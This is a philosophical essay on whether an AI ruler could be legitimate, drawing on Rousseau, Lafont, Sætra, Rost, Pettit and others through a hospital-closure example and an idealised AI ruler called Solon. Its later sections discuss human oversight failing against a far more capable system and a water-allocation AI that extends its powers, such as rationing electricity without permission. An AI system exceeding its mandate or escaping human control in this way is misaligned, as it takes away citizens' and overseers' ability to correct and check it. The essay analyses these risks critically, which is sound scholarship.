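*Integration* means that institutions people already accept as lawmakers, such as legislatures and public agencies, make the rules. They would revise the rules on a schedule and have to respond to petitions for changes. *Familiarity* means presenting the rules in forms that people in that country already know how to use. The government would publish a plain-language rulebook, keep its terms stable, and announce important changes in advance. *Contestation* means that people can have a decision reconsidered, within a published time limit, by impartial reviewers who can obtain the necessary records. Abiri adds that a public register should show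 how appeals have changed outcomes and the rules.

All this would make an AI system easier to live under. But the legitimacy Abiri has in mind is sociological. In an earlier article he says that AI needs normative legitimacy too, but he defines it as conformity with the values and beliefs of the people governed, so having it does not establish whether those beliefs are correct.

Abiri cites a study by Fu, Xu and Zhang, which found that Chinese respondents saw policies as more legitimate when they followed legal forms, even without guaranteed rights or independent courts. This held even for online censorship. Abiri takes the result as evidence that legal form helps to win recognition, and warns that organisations can exploit this through "legitimacy-washing". The result also means that a government could win recognition for an AI ruler that had no right to rule.

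### From authorship to self-government

Supporters of a public constitution could make a stronger claim, which does not depend on what people believe about the AI:

1. People are free when they obey laws that they have given themselves.
2. The citizens gave the AI its principles.
3. So when the citizens obey the AI, they obey themselves and remain free.

The first step comes from Jean-Jacques Rousseau, who wrote in *The Social Contract* (1762) that "obedience to a law which we prescribe to ourselves is liberty." Many contemporary philosophers doubt that this can be true of a democracy. A person is autonomous when important parts of her life are up to her. In a country of ten million voters, each has a say in the laws, but no law is up to any one of them.

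In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl (2022) reply that citizens can be *joint* authors of their political affairs. People are joint authors of something when it expresses their joint intentions. Two friends who write a song together are both its authors, even though neither had full control over the words. Democracy might similarly make all citizens joint authors of the tax code, although it cannot make anyone its sole author.

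In *Shared intentions, public reason, and political autonomy*, Neufeld (2019) also explains political autonomy through citizens' shared intentions, but he doubts that a voting procedure with some constraints is enough for full autonomy. He thinks citizens must also reason together as equals who impose rules on one another. A referendum on an AI's principles might therefore not give people full autonomy if they voted without giving each other reasons they could share.

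With enough debate and a fair vote, the first two steps could both be true. The conclusion still would not follow, because the citizens wrote the principles but the AI makes the decisions. The argument also needs the premise that the decisions express the same joint intentions as the principles.

Rousseau gives a reason to doubt this premise. In the chapter of *The Social Contract* headed "Sovereignty is inalienable", he argues that a people may want what a particular man wants today, but cannot commit itself to wanting whatever he will want tomorrow. A people that simply promises to obey has acquired a master. Citizens who voted to follow an AI however it interpreted their principles would be making a very similar promise.

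### What "protect the vulnerable first" leaves open

Suppose a citizens' assembly adopts the principle "protect the vulnerable first", voters ratify it, and an AI uses it to run a region's health budget. The AI closes the hospital in a hill town of 30,000 people. This saves 18 million a year, which pays for home nursing for 3,000 frail people elsewhere. The AI estimates that the nursing will prevent 20 deaths a year and that the longer ambulance journeys will cause five.

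The principle supports the closure if "the vulnerable" means the people in the poorest health, but counts against it if the phrase means the people with the fewest alternatives, such as elderly residents of the town who cannot drive to the next hospital. The assembly may have included supporters of both readings, who agreed on the wording because it did not force them to choose. In that case, they had no joint intention about the hospital for the AI to express.

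Rousseau's own theory suggests a reply. He holds that the people should make only general laws and leave particular cases to a separate government, which acts as their servant. An AI that applied the citizens' principles could be a government of this kind. Modern legislatures also delegate in very general terms. The US Congress told the Federal Communications Commission to license broadcasters according to the public interest, and in 1943 the Supreme Court ruled that this was enough guidance.

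The comparison helps the case for the AI less than it seems to. Rousseau's citizens can restrict or dismiss their government whenever they like. Congress can rewrite the commission's powers, question its members and cut its budget, and courts can overturn decisions it cannot justify. This control makes delegation tolerable. When the commission refuses a radio station a licence, hardly anyone would say that the American people made the decision, only that their representatives keep the commission in check.

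Slater (2025), in *Political Decision-making, Lottocracy, and AI*, illustrates the difference with an employer who tells her assistant to make decisions on a wide range of important matters. The assistant does not wrong her by making them, but she has not made those decisions herself, even if she would have chosen the same things.

An AI court could narrow the gap by ruling that "vulnerable" includes people who cannot travel. But the judges would then have written that detail, and the case might reach them only after the hospital had shut. Citizens would have a better claim to authorship if they or their parliament had debated hospital closures and written rules for them in advance.

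### People who never voted on the principles

Thomas Jefferson thought that the earth belonged to the living. In 1789 he calculated from mortality tables that most of the adults who adopted a constitution would be dead after about 19 years, and concluded that it should then expire. His worry also applies to an AI's constitution.

The table gives a rough estimate of how many current voters could have taken part in the original vote, assuming that people vote from the age of 18, live to 80 and are spread evenly across the ages between.

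| Years since the vote | Voters who were old enough to take part |
|---|---|
| 4 | 94% |
| 20 | 68% |
| 50 | 19% |

Slater imagines a society that votes every fifty years on whether to let an AI called Landru go on making all its policy. By the end of each period, about four in five voters would never have had a chance to approve the arrangement. Slater argues that authorisation has to be regular, because autonomy depends on how a life or a society goes over a long time, but he does not say exactly how often people should vote.

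National constitutions bind later generations too. The US Constitution dates from 1787, and few Americans think it lost its authority when its framers died. One reason is that Americans can amend it, though with great difficulty, and another is that each generation supplies new judges and legislators. The ban on "cruel and unusual punishments" has kept its wording, but people born two centuries later decide what counts as cruel. An AI trained on old principles has no such turnover, so its reading of them changes only if somebody retrains it or gives it new instructions.

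Regular renewal of the principles would largely answer Jefferson's worry, provided voters had an alternative. In Slater's story, the politicians have gone by the time Landru takes over, so voting to remove it could lead to chaos. Rousseau thought the people should meet at fixed intervals to decide whether to keep their form of government and whether to keep the same people in charge of it. For those votes to offer a real choice, a country under AI rule would have to keep officials and legislators who could take over.

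### Lafont on deferring blindly

If the assembly had 150 members in a country of ten million adults, only about one adult in 67,000 would take part. Supporters of such assemblies reply that the members resemble the population, so they reach the conclusions everyone would have reached with the same time and information.

The philosopher Cristina Lafont rejects this reply. In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), she points out that an assembly's members resemble the public when they arrive, but then hear evidence and change their minds, so their final opinions may differ from those of the people they are supposed to represent. They may also remain divided, and a citizen who was not there cannot know which side she would have joined. If she must accept the result anyway, she is deferring blindly, because she hands the decision to people she does not control without good reason to think that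 she would agree with them.

Lafont accepts some deference. Voters defer to members of parliament most of the time, but they can follow what their representatives do and remove them at the next election. Members of an assembly chosen by lot go home when it ends, so voters cannot vote them out. Lafont would keep these assemblies to inform and provoke public debate, but not to replace it.

A referendum would answer much of her objection. Slater mentions Ireland, where a citizens' assembly considered abortion before the whole electorate voted on it in 2018. Abiri's procedure also ends with public ratification. Even before they vote, people outside the assembly need not defer to it blindly, because they can read its arguments, find out who gave evidence, and trust its conclusions more on some subjects than on others.

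Countries also accept the decisions of juries, which are small groups of strangers. But a jury decides one case under laws it did not write, and its verdict does not set a principle that governs everyone else's hospitals, schools and taxes.

The harder problem for AI rule comes after the referendum, when the AI interprets the constitution. A resident of the hill town may have studied the constitution before voting for it. But when the AI closes her hospital, she has to accept an interpretation she did not choose, from a system she cannot question as she could a local politician. The referendum ended her blind deference to the assembly, but she now defers blindly to the AI unless she can contest how it applies the constitution.

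### Authorising what people do not understand

Slater argues that people cannot authorise political decisions they do not understand. This is similar to the way a patient who signs a form in a language she cannot read has not agreed to the operation. Slater relies on the philosopher Ben Colburn's view that autonomous people decide for themselves what is valuable and are responsible for the shape of their lives. The public cannot be responsible in this way for policies it knows nothing about. So even if Landru always chose the policies citizens would want if fully informed, they could not authorise its decisions without knowing its reasons.

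Slater's standard could be met, because only some people have to understand the explanation, and they can then explain it to others. Most of us learn about a budget this way. He would accept laws drafted by an AI if the public could learn why the AI chose them over the alternatives and then had a say in them.

The obvious reply is that voters do not understand much of what elected governments do either. Few could explain how a central bank sets interest rates. Lovett (2020) argues that if the common picture of voters is right, they know too little to foresee what their political choices will lead to, and they are so easily influenced that the choices are not really their own. He concludes that voters in existing democracies would then be unable to have this kind of autonomy. Anyone who rejects AI rule because of voters' ignorance therefore has to explain why that ignorance does not also count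 against elected government.

Part of the answer is that somebody usually understands a central bank's decision. Its governors can explain the decision to a parliamentary committee, and outside economists can dispute the explanation. Perhaps nobody would know why an AI ruler acted, because the reasons a model gives can differ from what produced its decision. The precedents that Abiri wants models to cite could likewise have played no part in their decisions.

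That matters less where outsiders can check the reasons given for a decision. Independent doctors, for example, could test the AI's figures for expected deaths and ambulance times without looking inside the model.

Lovett's concern about influence is harder to deal with. Before each vote on its principles, citizens would want to know how the AI had performed, and the AI would hold most of the information. If it also wrote the summaries people read, it would help form the intentions it was supposed to carry out. Elected governments do this too, but an opposition and a free press compete with them. Under AI rule, other people would need the same access to the records as the AI and the means to publish their own account.

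### When the closure would be the citizens' own

Suppose the region had handled the matter differently. Before the referendum, voters debated what "protect the vulnerable first" should mean in a dozen hard cases, including a hospital closure like this one. They decided that the number of lives saved should usually come first, but that nobody should live more than an hour from emergency care. They renewed the principle two years ago. When the AI proposed the closure, it published its figures, and independent doctors confirmed that the town would still be within the hour. The decision did not take effect for 90 days, during which residents could challenge it in an AI court and the regional parliament could vote to keep the hospital open. The delay had to come before the closure, because a right to reverse the decision would be of little use once the staff had left and the building had been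 sold.

Residents challenged the closure, and the parliament debated it and let it stand. The citizens could then fairly call the decision their own. A retired nurse in the town who had opposed it could say "we closed it, and I was against it", as people say of wars and taxes. If joint authorship can include people who lose a vote, she need not have wanted the closure, but she would need to share the intention to settle such questions together in this way and to have had a real chance of changing the result. A resident who had always rejected AI rule would not share that intention, so joint authorship would not explain why the decision bound him.

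The AI would still be ruling in this example, because its decision would have taken effect if nobody had acted. But the closure is the citizens' own mostly because of what happened outside the AI, in the court, the parliament and the debate about hard cases. Without these, the citizens would have written four words and the AI would have derived the rest from them.

Few decisions would get so much attention. Suppose the AI makes 20,000 decisions a year about the region's health service, and the court and parliament can examine 200 of them. Citizens might be joint authors of those 200, and of others that plainly follow from rules they had debated. They could call the remaining decisions theirs only in the sense that Americans might call the refusal of a radio licence theirs. For those remaining decisions, the AI would be an agency whose authority depended on how well the citizens could supervise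 it.

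## An AI ruler with every remedy applied: which objections remain

Even in the hospital example, a resident could complain that the AI might have misread the principle, or that nobody examined most of its other decisions. Better design could answer these complaints, so they do not show whether anything is wrong with AI rule itself. A harder test is to imagine a system without such faults and ask what objections remain.

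Call the system Solon, after the Athenian lawgiver. A country of ten million people has put it in place of parliament and the cabinet, so it sets taxes, writes laws and divides up the budget. The country has applied every remedy:

- A public institution built Solon and runs it, and no official can alter it alone.
- Its weights, training data and code are public, and anyone can check which version is in office.
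- Citizens debate and vote on its values every four years, with protections for minorities.
- Auditors independent of the institution that runs it examine it constantly.
- Its developers have proved that it follows the citizens' values, even in situations nobody foresaw.
- Judged by those values, its decisions are better than any that people would make, alone or together.

Nobody can overrule Solon between votes. No one knows how to build it, and some of its features may be impossible to combine. But better engineering would not answer an objection that applies even to Solon.

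### The four original objections

Solon removes two of the four original objections completely. No company chose its values, and the proof has confirmed its alignment.

The objection to concentrated power now applies to Solon itself instead of its operators. No small group can direct Solon, but nobody can stop it between votes.

The opacity objection only partly disappears. Rost separates opacity, where people lack the tools to see how a system reasons, from incomprehensibility, where they have full access and still cannot follow the reasoning. A diligent reader can follow a 200-page court judgment because judge and reader have the same kind of mind. Solon may govern better than people because it weighs considerations that no human mind can hold together, and making it reason like a judge would then reduce that advantage. For people who think legitimacy requires public reasons, the objection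 still applies to decisions that people cannot follow, whether they are made by Solon or by a human genius.

### Sætra's case for letting AI govern

Sætra (2020), in *A shallow defence of a technocracy of artificial intelligence*, argues for giving power to a system of this kind in three steps:

1. A society should judge policies by its fundamental moral values, and the first task of politics is to work out what those are.
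2. It should adopt the policies that do best by that standard.
3. In some areas, AI is better than people at finding and carrying out those policies.

Sætra concludes that AI should make policy in those areas. He does not claim that the third step is true yet, so he imagines a "magical decision box" of unknown origin. People give the box goals and limits, and it returns policies. Rigorous tests have shown that it beats human experts and have found no major errors, but nobody can work out how it reasons. Sætra thinks people could judge the box by its results, much as politicians care more about what a new tax system will do than about how economists arrived at it. He argues that if no human had made the box, no group would have a reason to object to its rule.

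He adds conditions for an AI that people have made. Citizens must decide the society's goals democratically, and the AI must be supervised and have a backup in case it fails. Solon meets the condition about goals but has no backup. A University of Oslo summary presents his argument partly as a challenge to people who value democracy, who may need new and stronger defences of it.

The challenge is fair, but his second step is about which policies a society should have, not who may impose them, so it doesn't answer Estlund's question about what makes an expert the boss.

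### Objections that would also rule out democracy

Critics of epistocracy often object to the kind of people who would rule. Estlund's "demographic objection" is that educated people may share features, such as class prejudice, that damage their political judgement more than education improves it. Sætra labels such arguments "the technocrats are people, too" and notes that some of them matter less if the technocrat is a machine. The demographic objection has little force against Solon, which belongs to no social class and whose developers have proved that it is aligned. This fits the claim in *AI rule and a fundamental objection to epistocracy*, by the philosopher Sean Donahue, that the popular objections to epistocracy do not apply to AI rulers.

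Mulligan, in *On the Compatibility of Epistocracy and Public Reason*, thinks the demographic objection fails even against human experts. He proposes a "viability constraint", under which an objection based on public reason is sound only if it permits at least one plausible form of government. He then applies the demographic objection to democracy. If each voter has a 52% chance of choosing the better of two options, a majority vote among more than 2,633 independent voters is more reliable than a despot who is right 98% of the time. But voters may share biases, such as underestimating the benefits of trade with foreigners, that cancel out this advantage. A reasonable person could suspect that they do, and Estlund treats a reasonable suspicion of this kind as enough to reject epistocracy. Gibbons, in *Are there demographic objections to democracy*, also finds that the reasoning behind the objection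 extends to democratic institutions.

Mulligan's constraint is a useful check on the remaining objections to Solon. An objection that applied just as strongly to an elected parliament would be an objection to being governed at all. But an objection can apply to two governments and still be stronger against one of them. Elected ministers and kings both have more power than other citizens, for example, but that does not make them equally objectionable.

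### A people's record of moral achievement

Donahue's own objection, which he thinks defeats every form of epistocracy, is that none gives a people adequate opportunity to develop a record of meaningful moral achievement. He means what a people achieves by acting together, though individuals could still be brave or generous under Solon.

Under Solon, voters would lose the ability to correct their own wrongs. Swiss history shows the value of that ability, and how long an injustice can last when its correction is left to voters. In 1959 Swiss men voted by about two to one against letting women vote in national elections. In 1971 they voted by about two to one in favour, and so corrected a wrong that the electorate had upheld. In the canton of Appenzell Innerrhoden, men kept refusing women a vote in cantonal affairs until the country's highest court imposed it in 1990. Women there gained the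 right too, but the men who had refused it can take no credit. Solon would likewise impose every reform on the electorate.

One reply is that Swiss women would have been better off if a wise ruler had given them the vote in 1959. It seems wrong to leave people under an injustice so that others can earn the credit for ending it. Solon's citizens could also take some credit for the values they chose. If they voted to give prisoners' welfare more weight, they would have achieved something, even if Solon worked out how prisons should change.

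The first part of this reply is very strong where basic rights are at stake. It is weaker for decisions such as how much foreign aid to give, where a country may do more than justice demands. Choosing values also does not make up for all of the loss, because agreeing that generosity matters is easier than paying for it. A people that votes for generosity but never has to decide who will bear the cost has achieved rather little.

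A council of human sages would take away the same opportunity, so the objection applies to any ruler the people have not chosen and do not direct. It shows that the people would lose something under Solon's rule, but not that Solon would have no right to rule. A people might decide that better government was worth the loss.

### Whether a machine can make people inferior

Solon would make citizens more equal in one way than any parliament has, because no citizen would govern another. Relational egalitarians, who think equality is mainly about how people relate to one another, might therefore welcome Solon.

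*Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation* (2022) describes an ideal society whose members recognise one another as moral equals and whose institutions support that equality. If one person has power over another, they presumably stand in a hierarchy. Good intentions do not answer the objection to this hierarchy, because the objection concerns the fact that someone exercises power as well as what they use it for, as *Automatic Authorities* (2024) explains.

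The philosopher Niko Kolodny thinks the central problem of political authority is that being ruled places people below other individuals with whom they have a claim to stand as equals. Valliere's *Hierarchy and Anarchy* draws on Kolodny's view that such inferiority is objectionable even when nobody has noticed it. If villagers discovered that one family had secretly controlled their council for twenty years, they would have a complaint about all twenty years, even if the family had never looked down on them.

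Now suppose they discover that a formula had made the council's decisions, with nobody behind it. They might be angry about the deception, but it is hard to say whose inferiors they had been. Sparks and Jayaram (2022) similarly argue in *Rule by Automation* that because relational theories object to domination and hierarchy among humans, they give strong reasons to replace officials' discretion with automated systems. By this reasoning, Solon would wrong people less than a human sage would, and perhaps less than an elected minister does.

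Daniel Viehoff's work gives egalitarians a possible answer. As Rost notes, Viehoff rejects experts' claim to political authority without doubting their expertise. He thinks democratic decisions can bind people because following them lets citizens live together without some having more control than others. Following Solon's decisions would also allow this, so Viehoff's view favours a parliament only if equality requires citizens to *share* control. Two sisters whose inheritance is controlled by a trustee have equal control over it because neither has any, but they don't share control as they would if they managed it together.

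Sparks and Jayaram acknowledge a version of relational theory that values good relationships with those in power, and citizens could not have such relationships with a formula. *Automatic Authorities* also links social equality to an equal opportunity to shape the shared terms of life, whether or not people take it. Solon's citizens have that opportunity when they vote on values, but not when Solon turns those values into laws.

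Kolodny's complaint about inferiority therefore applies to human rulers but mostly not to Solon. It would apply if some people gained special influence, for example a police chief who chose which of Solon's laws to enforce. It might also apply if Solon had a will and interests of its own, since obeying it would then be more like obeying a person. The demand for shared control applies to any ruler the people did not choose, but only under theories that say equality requires shared control.

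### Whether people could control a superior mind

Pettit holds that people are unfree if someone could interfere with them at will, regardless of anyone's social rank. He thinks a state avoids dominating its citizens only when they share control over it equally. Solon's citizens must wait up to four years to change anything, so Solon seems to dominate them.

Rost adds that citizens might be unable to control such a system even if the law allowed it, because oversight depends on rulers and ruled having roughly comparable minds. With a central bank, one check can make up for another. If the bank's published reasoning is poor, legislators with economists on their staff can still question its governor, and politicians can eventually appoint a new one. But each of these checks requires overseers who can evaluate the work, so they all fail together when a system is far more capable than its overseers.

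Suppose Solon closes the country's ports for a month to prevent a banking collapse, and no collapse follows. The closure may have worked, or there may never have been any danger. To find out, citizens would need to understand the economy almost as well as Solon does. Statistics would help only if citizens could tell whether the figures measured the right things, and Rost thinks a sufficiently advanced system might be the only one able to judge that. His objection already assumes that the system is at least trying to do its job, so proving that Solon is aligned does not answer it.

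A defender of Solon can reply that it only has to govern better than people, which does not require a mind they cannot understand. Rost accepts that oversight can work when the gap between overseer and overseen is moderate, as it is with central bankers. Checking a decision is also often easier than making one, just as someone who cannot solve a sudoku can check the finished grid. Economists might be able to check most of Solon's budget, even if they could not assess the closure of the ports.

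The defender can also deny that Solon interferes *at will*. A slave with a kind master is still unfree because the master could become cruel tomorrow. If the proof is right, Solon could not change in this way because it has to follow the citizens' values, which makes it more like a law than a master.

This is a good reply when the values settle the decision. When they leave a choice open, as "protect the vulnerable first" did for the hospital, Solon makes the choice and citizens can do nothing about it until the next vote. Some domination therefore remains on Pettit's account of freedom. That objection applies to any human or AI ruler whom citizens cannot control. The further problem, that people could not use their control even if they had it, applies only to AI rulers far more capable than their subjects, because no human ruler has ever been that far ahead.

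### Nobody to answer for a decision

Suppose Solon decides against strengthening a dam because the money will save more lives elsewhere. It makes the best possible estimate of the risk, but the dam fails and 40 people die. Under an elected government, the families could demand that a minister meet them, explain the decision and perhaps resign, but under Solon they would struggle to find anyone responsible. The citizens chose decent values, the developers trained the system properly, and the auditors correctly found no fault. The remedies make Solon more trustworthy, but they also leave fewer people at fault when something goes wrong.

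*Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) lists taking responsibility for tough decisions among the things a good superior does, and argues that whether an AI can fill a role depends on whether it has the capacities the role requires. Solon could write the families a moving letter but would have no career or reputation to lose. Rost observes that replacing the person in charge has no equivalent when the decision-maker is not a person.

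Human officials do not have the better claim to decide just because they can explain themselves. Cox (2026) gives reasons to doubt both the argument that humans should decide because they can explain their decisions and the argument that machines should decide because they make better ones. But the families want someone to accept responsibility for the choice as well as explain it.

Sætra suggests making the AI's producers legally responsible, or setting up a human council to control it. Punishing the producers would be unfair in this case, since they did nothing wrong. A council looks more promising, but blaming its members for the dam would make them scapegoats if they had no power to overrule Solon, and would be little fairer if they had that power but could not follow Solon's reasoning.

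Another reply is that the families need compensation, the truth and safer dams, none of which requires a culprit. Air accident investigators look for causes without assigning blame, partly because people then speak more freely. Elected governments often spread responsibility so widely that nobody resigns anyway. This reply deals with most of what the families need. But the state accepted a risk to their relatives' lives to save others, and it owes them an acknowledgement of this from someone acting on its behalf, just as it still owes a prisoner reasons when a machine decides her case. With no parliament or cabinet, it is unclear who could give that acknowledgement.

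Sætra has since sounded more worried about this. In *The Problem of Democracy with Henrik Skaug Sætra*, an interview on the podcast Pondering AI, he asks who is accountable, and who the state is, when chatbots replace the officials people deal with.

The objection that an AI ruler cannot bear responsibility is the most specific to AI of those that remain. Subjects can hold even a hereditary king responsible, as the English did when they put Charles I on trial in 1649. The objection probably applies to any AI ruler that people could build soon, though it could lapse if a future AI became a moral agent. It undermines legitimacy only under theories that require someone to answer for political decisions. Under a theory based only on results, the lack of responsibility would be a drawback at most.

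### The value of taking part

Aristotle called human beings political animals, and on one reading he thought they fulfil their nature only by governing themselves. If that view is right, Solon would harm people even while making them richer and safer.

In his 2020 article, Sætra replies that few people take part in politics now, and that on another reading Aristotle ranked the philosopher's life above the statesman's. He adds that leaving the technical work to AI might even bring more people into politics, because values are easier to discuss than tax schedules. He cites WeBuildAI, a project in which people helped design an algorithm for distributing donated food. The algorithm made the service more efficient, and people also thought the results were fairer.

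On the podcast, however, he gives a good reason to doubt his earlier proposal. Democratic politics is slow and messy, he says, partly because people use it to learn what others want and to work out their own goals. A society's goals are therefore not fixed, so citizens can't simply hand them to a machine. He thinks local politics is especially valuable for this kind of learning, and warns against going "all out" on technocracy.

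Suppose a town can afford either a swimming pool or a late bus. While arguing over the choice, residents learn that many older people never go out in the evening because they cannot get home. Some residents then change their minds about what the town owes older people, which they probably would not have done if asked to rank "health" against "mobility". Solon's citizens would vote on values every four years without making such choices. They might gradually become worse at choosing values, and Solon would faithfully carry out their less considered votes. Replacing everyday politics could therefore weaken the remedy meant to make Solon democratic.

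Solon could leave decisions about the pool and the bus to the town, and people could practise politics in unions and schools. That would help, but Solon would then rule less. Mulligan's check applies here too, because most citizens of a large democracy do little more than vote every few years. But they are free to campaign, join a party or stand for the local council.

The objection therefore applies to any ruler, human or machine, that leaves people little to decide. It threatens the ruler's legitimacy only under theories that say legitimacy requires public participation. Under other theories, good enough government could make up for the lost participation.

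### Whether Solon could rule people who control it

Several of these objections depend on the rule that nobody can overrule Solon between votes. The country could drop that rule and let citizens reverse Solon's decisions, change its values or switch it off at any time. But if people can ignore whatever Solon decides, it seems to be an adviser rather than a ruler, and if they cannot, the objections about domination and answerability return.

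The dilemma is weakened by the fact that "people" can mean each citizen or all of them together. A tax law binds an unwilling shopkeeper even though a majority in parliament could repeal it. Solon's decisions could likewise bind each citizen even if citizens together could overturn them. In many countries parliament can dismiss the prime minister by a vote of no confidence, but that does not make the prime minister only an adviser.

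Like the AI that closed the hospital, Solon would still rule if its decisions took effect unless a majority stopped them. Parliament could again examine only a small share of those decisions, and Rost warns that a formal power to override a system is not enough if people cannot use it in practice.

Elected governments face a similar dilemma. A government could hardly plan a budget if voters could reverse any part of it every day, but a government that voters could never remove would be a tyranny. Democracies deal with this through fixed terms, courts and regular elections.

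When voters remove a politician, they replace her with someone of roughly similar ability, so a change of government is usually safe. Removing Solon would mean returning to human rulers who, by assumption, make worse decisions, and who would have less experience the longer Solon had governed. Citizens might have the same legal power to remove their ruler as they do now, but they would be much less able to use it.

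### Authority for a fixed term or in a narrow field

In an emergency, the ancient Romans could give great power to a dictator, who held office for at most six months and had to preserve the constitution. According to tradition, Cincinnatus took the post in 458 BC, ended a military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. Rost thinks this worked because a dictator was not vastly more capable than other Romans, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he had not. The limits did not last, and in 44 BC Julius Caesar became dictator for life.

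A country could likewise give Solon authority that would expire after four years unless citizens renewed it. Automatic expiry is safer than a right to remove Solon, because power would return to people if nobody acted. But the parliament and civil service that took over would need to have done enough real work while Solon governed to stay competent.

It could also limit Solon to one field. If Solon decided only how much river water each farm and town could take, and parliament had to renew Solon's authority every five years, this would resemble arrangements that many people already accept. Mulligan points out that American government agencies make rules backed by criminal law and need not follow the public's comments on them. Sætra also proposes a limited role for AI, restricted by a constitution and under a human council.

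Most of the objections would be much weaker against a water authority of this kind. People would still govern everything else, so they could achieve things together and practise politics. The minister who asked parliament to renew the arrangement could answer for its results, and engineers could check many of the authority's decisions. Pettit's followers would want farmers to have a right of appeal to a human court, which the law could easily provide.

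But the mandate might not stay narrow. Rost describes three ways it can grow. Parliament may be so pleased with the system that it also hands over farm subsidies and then land use. In a severe drought, the system may start rationing electricity without permission because the pumps need it, and a grateful public may approve afterwards. The boundaries are also vague from the start, since the water supply affects where people can build houses. Each extension might be sensible, and parliament might vote for many of them, but together they could turn the water authority back into Solon.

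Rost suggests a different defence against each of these: a constitution that makes it hard to delegate new powers, crisis rules written in advance, and an independent body to settle disputes about boundaries. These are all familiar kinds of law, and they could probably work as long as the people enforcing them still understood water policy well enough to tell when the system had exceeded its powers.

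Limiting Solon to a narrow mandate like this removes most of its appeal. If superior judgement is a reason to let Solon allocate water, it is also a reason to let it run the schools and the army. Anyone who would let Solon allocate only water must think that something besides good decisions matters in those other fields, such as self-government or having someone to hold responsible.
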